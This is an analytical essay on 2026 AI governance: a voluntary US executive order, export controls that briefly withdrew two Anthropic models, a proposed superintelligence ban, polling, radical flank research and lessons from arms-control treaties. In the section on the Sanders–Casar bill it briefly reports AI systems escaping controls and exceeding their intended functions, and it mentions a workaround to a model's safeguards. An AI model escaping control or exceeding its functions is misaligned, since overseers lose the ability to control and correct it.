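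The US order signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a clearly voluntary framework. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that could help someone design a virus but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. Under the order, the section on the framework cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence.

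Sanders said it was good news that Trump had acknowledged the threat, but complained that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reports. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They reportedly finished it in early August but kept it secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

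### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to export controls. It told Anthropic that foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, could no longer have access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export licence. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

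Legally, the directive was a conditional limit, since Anthropic could apply for a licence. In practice it halted the use of both models, though it did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones. Its legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had advised companies for years that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

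The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, another company, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said this workaround could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

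The government also had a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell a safety motive from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. If other models could do the same things, a security report does not explain well why officials singled out Anthropic, though it can explain why they acted that week.

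The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, then lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. According to Baran (2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

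Other companies could see what might happen if they refused a request. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly approved a wide release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it starkly contradicts the June order. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the order's disclaimer covers only the section that contains it and leaves the agencies' other powers intact. But the system lacks the main advantage of a conditional limit, which is that companies know what they have to do to get permission.

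In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write the standards if the government is going to switch models on and off.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders went further on 23 September, when he and Representative Greg Casar published a bill that combines a ban, a moratorium and a conditional limit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. Individuals who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution.

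The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders might cover more than its title suggests. The bill's summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, while FLI's definition requires AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all of them. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet the bill's definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or help design biological weapons. Companies already test their models for both, and a strict reading could ban current products.

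Advocates seem to have influenced this bill more than any other American measure. Another part of its definition, which covers AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty. Sanders had also spoken at an FLI-backed conference on AI legislation a week earlier. But according to MeriTalk, his office justified the bill by pointing to recent cases in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or gone beyond their intended functions. His March bill quoted FLI's call for a prohibition but would not have banned superintelligence, so the summer's incidents may have persuaded him to go further.

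Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had criticized the June order for being voluntary, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Promises at the UN and between Washington and Beijing

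World leaders discussed AI in New York the same week. On 21 September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries issued a declaration calling for people to keep control of AI. A UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards, according to Aguirre. The declaration committed its supporters to a principle, but none of these events stopped any company from training a model.

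Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall. Later that week, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel could help one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it does not limit what either builds.

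Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, where Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump again rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and Biden made a similar commitment in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding appears to cover many more decisions. But neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds could count as "involved".

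### Companies' own pauses

OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026, but no government is known to have ordered the pauses. Reuters reported that the company also shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in late September after the model fell short in alignment tests.

These pauses came closer to FLI's 2023 request than anything a government did, because they stopped training, not just public access. But the letter asked for a verifiable pause that included every leading developer. OpenAI acted alone, and its competitors could continue. Outsiders also depend largely on companies to disclose such events. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

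### Advocates, incidents and security

The table gives the best-supported cause of each step in 2026, though officials may have had reasons they did not disclose.

| Step | Ban, condition or promise | What it stopped | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary promise | Nothing | Security concerns about Mythos |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Condition | Access to two models, for up to 19 days | A security report, and perhaps hostility to the company |
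| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary promise, under pressure | Wide release, for about two weeks | A government request, soon after the action against Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pauses | Voluntary moratoriums | Some training, for days or weeks | Incidents and internal safety concerns |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed ban, moratorium and condition | Nothing | Advocates and incidents |
| Declaration by 22 countries | Promise | Nothing | Probably incidents, with some help from advocates |
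| US–China understandings | Promises | Nothing known | Probably security concerns |

Advocates' influence is easiest to see in the bill, which has not become law. Officials worried about hacking took the steps that kept models from users, but they did not ask for a general pause. Trump in particular kept describing AI as a race the United States had to win.

Advocates may have had more influence indirectly, by helping to create institutions that governments later used. Anthropic says the British institute set up in 2023 helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Without several years of such testing, officials might have found it harder to ask for early access in 2026. But they might also have got the idea from ordinary cybersecurity work, where outside experts have tested software for decades. If the unpublished American framework includes tests for AI escaping human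 control as well as for hacking, that would suggest officials had taken up some of the advocates' concerns.

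## Does demanding a ban help or hurt groups that ask for less?

When Sanders and Casar proposed outlawing superintelligence, the Alliance for Secure AI praised them and then asked for something milder. The bill may have made the Alliance's own requests look reasonable, but it may also have given opponents an excuse to treat everyone who worries about AI as a prohibitionist. Sociologists call both possibilities radical flank effects, the helpful or harmful consequences that radicals' actions have for moderates (Morgan, 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*). Herbert Haines, whose book Morgan was reviewing, coined the term in his research on the American civil rights movement.

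Demanding a ban can help more moderate groups, because a request for safety tests sounds modest to someone who has just heard a demand to shut down the industry. A dramatic protest can also help if it gets the issue into the news and reporters then call the moderates. But radicals hurt the moderates' cause when people dislike the radicals and assume that the moderates want the same thing.

### Donations to civil rights groups

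Haines doubted the common view that black radicals had done the civil rights movement more harm than good, and he tested it by measuring how much money civil rights organizations received from outsiders such as churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest, reports that he covered seven major organizations from 1952 to 1970. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, he found no white backlash in the figures, and white donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP as more radical ones became active.

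Donations are good evidence of support because they cost the donor something. But Americans also saw televised police attacks on peaceful marchers in those years, which could have raised donations on their own. Haines's radicals also differed from the moderates in several ways. His later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicalism by how legitimate a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders. By this definition, a group that politely lobbies for a ban is radical only in its objective, and only to people who find a ban unreasonable.

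### Radical demands and radical tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that varied a group's demand separately from its tactics. Participants first read about an activist group whose demand and tactics differed between participants, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

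The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants and varied an advocacy group's demands and tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals, which is close to the difference between a conditional limit and a ban. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails at meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. In the version with radical tactics, its members damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

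Radical tactics helped the moderates slightly. Average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both increases are about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between participants. After reading about radicals who threw stones, participants saw the moderates as less radical and identified more with the moderates.

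A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The peaceful group with a radical demand is the closest match to a law-abiding campaign for a ban. Support for the moderates was higher when the peaceful group's demand was radical rather than moderate, by 0.2 points out of seven in one experiment and 1.8 out of 100 in the other, but differences that small could easily be chance. The radical demand did hurt the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

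If these results carry over to AI, ControlAI's lobbying for prohibition makes ControlAI less popular but has little effect on support for groups that want licensing. Blockades of AI companies' offices, which a small group called Stop AI has tried, would do more to raise support for the moderates. But the experiments made it easy to contrast the two groups, because participants read about one after the other and were not told that the groups might be secretly allied. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that opponents who linked the groups could weaken or even reverse the effect.

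Later experiments disagree about tactics too. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that a radical group increased support for moderates in a British experiment but not in an American one, where it only made the radicals less popular. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no benefit for moderates, and the protests it described also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which disruption alienated people from the activists but not from the wider cause. The most consistent finding is that the radicals themselves lose support.

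### Protests outside the laboratory

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues knew the dates in advance, so they could survey the same 1,415 people before and after. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024) found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

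The protests probably caused only part of that rise. In Social Change Lab's data, each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the total increase in support. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and may explain some of the rest. It may also explain the link between awareness and support, because anyone who followed climate news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both groups. The researchers reply that if summit coverage were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been linked to more support for climate policies, and it was not.

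This survey also provides little evidence about the effect of demands, because Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth both wanted an end to new oil and gas licences. They differed mainly in their methods.

A German study suggests that any benefit to moderate groups is short-lived and depends on the audience. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments for their attitude to the moderate group Fridays for Future. More coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, predicted friendlier articles about Fridays for Future within 30 days. Comments became friendlier at left-leaning outlets and more hostile at right-leaning ones. These patterns did not hold over longer periods, which matters because a campaign for a treaty may take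 ten years.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, provides the clearest polling comparison of support for an AI ban and support for conditions. The "ban" in its questions is a moratorium with an exit condition. It would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until more research proved them safe. The "guardrails" option would require companies to take safety and security measures, including some to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control.

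| Restriction | Alternative | Chose the restriction | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban | Guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | Disagree with the statement | 82% | 8% |

Support for the same ban was therefore 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with guardrails. The AI Policy Institute concludes that people chose the ban mainly because they opposed having no rules, which seems right.

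The questions also favoured guardrails by describing them as measures that prevent disasters. Campaigners who want a ban doubt that such measures would work, and a respondent who shared that doubt could express it only by choosing the ban. The options are also close to each other, as the exact wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows. At least 48% of respondents must have preferred guardrails to a ban while also agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, a position that is also a moratorium if read strictly.

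Exit conditions probably make a ban more popular, though the polls differ in too many other ways to show how much. The statement with 82% support had one. So did a question in a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, summarized in PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*, where 64% said nobody should develop AI at or beyond human level until someone can prove it safe and controllable. Support may be lower without an exit condition. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), only 31% of the public agreed with government bans on AI that has subjective experience, while 66% agreed with regulating it immediately, though this is a different and stranger kind of AI. A better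 test would ask a random half of one sample about a ban with an exit condition, and the other half about the same ban without one.

Respondents in other polls also preferred restraint short of a complete stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted humans to keep control. Respondents to the poll in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) were judging a description of the bill, because the poll appeared almost two weeks before the sponsors published it. The 68% support seems to conflict with the other polls, but it is close to the 63% who preferred a temporary ban to no regulation.

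None of these polls shows whether hearing about a ban makes people like guardrails more. Researchers have instead mostly tested which dangers to mention. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction, the usual reason for demanding a ban on superintelligence, did least to make them willing to act.

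Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on American focus groups held that summer. Conservatives distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but accepted specific measures such as government testing and a kill switch. Warnings from AI executives did not persuade them that AI could be catastrophic, but an account of the cyberattack on Hugging Face did. Focus groups are small, and these were designed to find effective messages. Still, they suggest that a moderate group gains more from a real incident and a concrete proposal than from the presence of a more radical group.

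### Do officials react like the public?

Diplomats and legislators are not much like the participants in these experiments. Contrast works best on people who know little about either group, but a diplomat who has dealt with the same campaigners for years already knows what each of them wants. Diplomats also often have instructions from a ministry, so their impressions of a group have little effect on the position they take.

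Public opinion can still influence officials indirectly. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause, says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but said she could not act without public support. PauseAI has an interest in telling this story because it uses it to argue for building a mass movement, but elected politicians do often reason this way.

Diplomats seem less responsive than the public to calls for a ban. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, presented Americans with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, then asked for their views. Majorities found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% ultimately wanted their government to work for it. At the Geneva talks in November 2026, the United States still wanted voluntary norms.

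Experts may also differ from the public on which demands are reasonable. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports that 66% of AI researchers disagreed with outright bans, compared with 41% of the public. Governments get much of their technical advice from such researchers, so ministers' advisers could consider a demand radical even if voters consider it moderate.

### Asking for more than you expect

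Some campaigners defend demanding a ban as an opening bid. Suppose rules range from 0 (no rule) to 100 (a full ban), and lawmakers tend to settle halfway between the campaigners' demand and an industry that wants no rule. Campaigners who ask for 60 would get 30, and those who ask for 100 would get 50.

Demanding a ban helps groups that ask for less only if lawmakers settle on a midpoint between the opposing demands. Where every state has a veto, the rule can be no stricter than the most reluctant state will accept. If that state would reject even a conditional limit, demanding a ban gets no stricter a rule than demanding the limit would. At the Geneva talks, Russia reportedly objected to "restrictions" as well as "prohibitions", so it would probably have accepted only a very weak rule.

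A psychology experiment also suggests that a large request makes people more likely to accept a smaller one only if the same person makes both. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and about 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, and then asked for just the zoo trip after students refused, half agreed. The gain disappeared when a different person made the second request, apparently because students had been returning a concession and the second person had not made one. An organization that demands a ban and then settles for licensing might benefit in the same way, but a moderate group would not benefit from another organization's demand unless officials saw the two as one movement.

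Moderates can also use the ban as a threat. A lobbyist for licensing could point an AI company to the 63% who prefer a temporary ban to no regulation, and suggest that blocking every rule is risky. The company has reason to listen only if it thinks a ban could pass, and the current Congress is unlikely to pass one.

Many people who demand a ban are unwilling to trade it away, so their demand is not an opening bid. Landmine campaigners refused to discuss self-destruct timers, and countries that wanted to outlaw all cloning held up a treaty against cloning babies. Such a demand hurts moderates most when its supporters prefer no rule to a weak one and have enough votes to block a compromise. The groups that want to ban superintelligence have few votes in any legislature, and some of them, including the Future of Life Institute, also ask for licensing.

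The main risk for moderates in the AI debate is therefore being associated with groups that demand a ban. An opponent of licensing can quote a call for 20-year prison sentences and claim that all the safety groups want this. But opponents also dismiss much milder proposals. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its technological lead, an argument that applies to licensing as much as to a ban. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering when the company was asking for transparency rules. If nobody demanded a ban, these critics would have less to quote, but they could still make their main argument.

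Moderates can reduce the risk by publicly disagreeing with the ban, as the Alliance for Secure AI did. Simpson and colleagues expect this to strengthen the contrast between moderates and groups that demand a ban. But public disagreement could also offend people who want a ban and would otherwise have called their representatives to support a licensing bill.

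## Do bans change what states do more than conditions?

Comparing how often states break bans with how often they break conditional limits does not show which kind of rule changes behavior more, because states choose which rules to accept. Suppose that 80 out of 100 states would never use a certain weapon, and those 80 join a ban on it. They all comply, but the ban has not changed what any of them do. If 15 of the 20 states outside the ban use the weapon, a researcher will find 0% use among members and 75% among non-members, and may credit the ban with the difference.

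Now suppose that states had instead agreed on a conditional limit requiring a self-destruct timer, and that all 100 joined because they could keep the weapon. Ten of the 15 states that use the weapon install the timer and five do not. The limit has a worse compliance record than the ban, but it changed the behavior of ten states, while the ban changed none. Conditional limits tend to attract states that want the weapon, so compliance figures tend to make bans look more effective than they are.

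### Easy treaties and demanding ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the general argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance does not show that a treaty has changed what states do. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states keep most treaties without much threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member deciding that rehearsals are useless because orchestras make no more mistakes after rehearsals are cut, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise prefer treaties they can keep, so Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would have done otherwise.

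By this measure, the early nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow. A 1972 agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers, was far more ambitious, but states cheated on it. The United States built two carriers of about 36,000 tons despite a 33,000-ton limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% bigger than announced. Even if states partly violate an ambitious limit, it can change what they do more than a shallow one that they all obey.

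In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) tried to measure the selection effect using an International Monetary Fund rule. States that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions. Among up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997, those that had accepted the rule had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. But many had lifted their restrictions before signing. The share with restrictions began to fall about four years earlier, dropping from 70% to 31%.

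An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons accounted for measurable differences between states, such as economic growth, and estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also tried to account for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to free markets. She estimated that signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a state lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

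Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Governments that intend to comply are more likely to sign, but after signing they have a reputation to lose. Some may also change their policy before signing because of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein's model included a variable that identified which states had already signed, which makes its estimates unreliable. When they reran her model, the first-year effect was about 10 points with the correction for selection and 14 without it, so selection explained much less than she thought. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and got an effect close to Simmons's original one.

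The experts therefore disagreed widely about one rule, even with 3,100 yearly observations, and weapons treaties provide much less data. Von Stein's advice to look at what states did long before they signed is still useful. It is the reason to doubt that the cluster munitions treaty started American restraint, which had begun five years earlier.

### How a treaty can change behavior

A treaty can change behavior through domestic law. Once a parliament has made it a crime to possess a weapon, a general who wants it back needs parliament to change the law, and a company that sells it risks prosecution. Monitoring can also help, even when campaigners do it and rely mainly on exposing violators, as Petrova notes of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Domestic law and monitoring can support conditional limits just as well as bans.

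Stigmatization favours bans, as landmine campaigners argued. It also biases the comparison between members and non-members in the opposite direction, by hiding some of the ban's effect. If stigma persuaded all 15 users outside the ban to stop, members and non-members would behave identically, and the researcher would find no effect even though the ban had ended all use of the weapon. The United States has long observed most of the mine treaty's rules without joining it, which suggests that such effects are real but doesn't show how common they are.

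### Strict rules with few members

A strict rule may do less good than a weak one if it drives away states that use the weapon. Suppose 20 states use a weapon and each kills 50 civilians a year with it. A ban that four of them join and obey saves 200 lives a year. A limit that cuts the deaths each member causes by a quarter also saves 200 if the other 16 join it. If the ban's stigma leads the 16 states outside it to use the weapon 10% less, the ban saves another 80. If half of the limit's members ignore it, the limit saves only 100.

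Downs and colleagues explain why agreements with strict rules often have few members. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Stricter rules need harsher punishment, and one solution is to leave out the states most likely to cheat. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states must always choose between strict rules and broad membership.

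More binding rules can also discourage states from joining. Democracies are generally keen to join environmental agreements, but Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) argue in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* that legally stricter ones may deter them, because their leaders expect to be punished politically at home for breaking a promise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a total ban with inspectors, yet 193 states have joined it. Most of them had no chemical weapons to give up, but the United States and Russia destroyed tens of thousands of tons. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again.

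### Checking a ban and checking a limit

A total ban can be easier to verify than a limit, as with landmines. A limit on numbers requires an inspector to count every weapon. Limits on use are often even harder to verify, because someone has to be watching when a violation happens.

Downs and colleagues take an unusually clear test from Ronald Mitchell's work on oil tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were often three to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 states agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Both rules were conditional limits, but the second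 worked better because officials could check compliance in port and punish violators.

A ban loses its advantage when civilian and forbidden versions look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and how widely armies and industries use each one. Wide use matters because inspectors who visit a drone factory, for example, may learn about many products that no treaty covers. Military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart for cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. These technologies were also widely used, and states reached almost no agreements to limit them.

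The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a total ban without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly disguised as civilian research. A stricter ban would not have exposed the programme, since much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons.

Nuclear technology has a similar problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for most of its members but lets them enrich uranium if they accept inspections. This condition makes it possible to check the ban. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted it because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little else of value.

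*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), written mainly under contract to OpenAI, concludes that the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems had some. Undetected cheating would count as a success by this measure.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms control deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

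The deterrence half of their model can be roughly illustrated with invented numbers. Keeping a deal is worth 40 to a government. A secret programme would cost 5 and have a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 100, so the expected gain from cheating is 15. The government loses the 40 if monitors catch the programme or if the programme succeeds, because everyone would then see the weapon. To deter cheating, monitors therefore need at least a 22% chance of catching an unfinished programme. If the weapon is worth 200, they need about 84%, and if it is worth more than 225, even perfect monitoring is not enough. Deterring states from building more valuable weapons therefore requires more intrusive inspections, which also reveal the most about the state being inspected.

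Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also ran his personal security, so inspecting it could have helped plotters kill him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. He also hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of inspections was not the only obstacle to a lasting deal.

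Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. Battleships were easier to limit because they took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. States did not agree on such limits for aircraft or armies, since a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in 1987, when they banned all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections almost anywhere, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Negotiators settled for much narrower access, with a sensor at a factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of legal ones. The total ban probably helped, because a limit on numbers would have required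 inspectors to keep counting missiles on mobile launchers.

Better technology doesn't necessarily make this easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve both monitoring and espionage.

### Military value and the form of the rule

Researchers who compare many weapons usually give more weight to the weapon's characteristics than to the treaty's wording. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) draws six criteria from the history of weapons law: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, disruptiveness, notoriety and whether doctors can treat the wounds. A year later, Watts applied them to autonomous weapons and found mixed evidence. He thought a widely ratified treaty was unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be, and ten years later states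 still have no such treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) use two broader criteria: desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people think it is, and feasibility, which covers the social and political factors that help or hinder an agreement. Their cases run from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which draws on earlier work by Watts and Scharre, says that arms control is more likely to succeed when the lines are clear and harder when many actors can get the technology.

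Scharre and Lamberth look at attempts to control weapons, while Vaynman and Volpe include every technology that meets their definition, whether or not anyone tried to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe's sample is better, but they mainly study whether states could reach an agreement and how states designed it, so an agreement that didn't change what states did could still count as a success.

A few well-known rules allow a rough test of whether military value predicts the outcome better than the form of the rule does.

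| Rule | Form | Military value | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Limit on numbers and size | High | Mostly kept to it until the mid-1930s |
| Poison gas, 1925 | Ban on use | Low against an enemy with masks and gas of its own, higher otherwise | Mostly obeyed it against equals and sometimes broke it against weaker enemies |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | Conditional limit (get the crew to safety first) | High | Abandoned it in the Second World War |
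| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Ban on one type | High | Destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban on one type | Low | Have apparently kept to it |

Poison gas is the best evidence that a weapon's military value affects whether states use it, because the rule stayed the same while the weapon's usefulness varied. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, but the European powers did not use it on each other's armies in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation explains much of this difference.

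Agreements to give up battleships and missiles are harder to explain by the weapons' value alone. Governments wanted these weapons but gave them up because their rivals did too and they could check that the rivals had complied. A weapon's value in an arms race is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will trade it away. Analysts also tend to judge value in hindsight, and may call a weapon useless because armies abandoned it.

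In these cases, military value predicts the outcome better than whether a rule is a ban or a condition. But the form of a rule can matter a great deal when it determines what inspectors can see, as it did with the tanker rules. Five hand-picked weapons rules and one pollution rule can't show whether military value or form matters more in general.

### How rules weaken

Bans often end in public, because a state that leaves a treaty usually has to announce it. The five departures from the mine ban were public, as was the end of several agreements with Moscow. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe as abandoned, and notes that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023.

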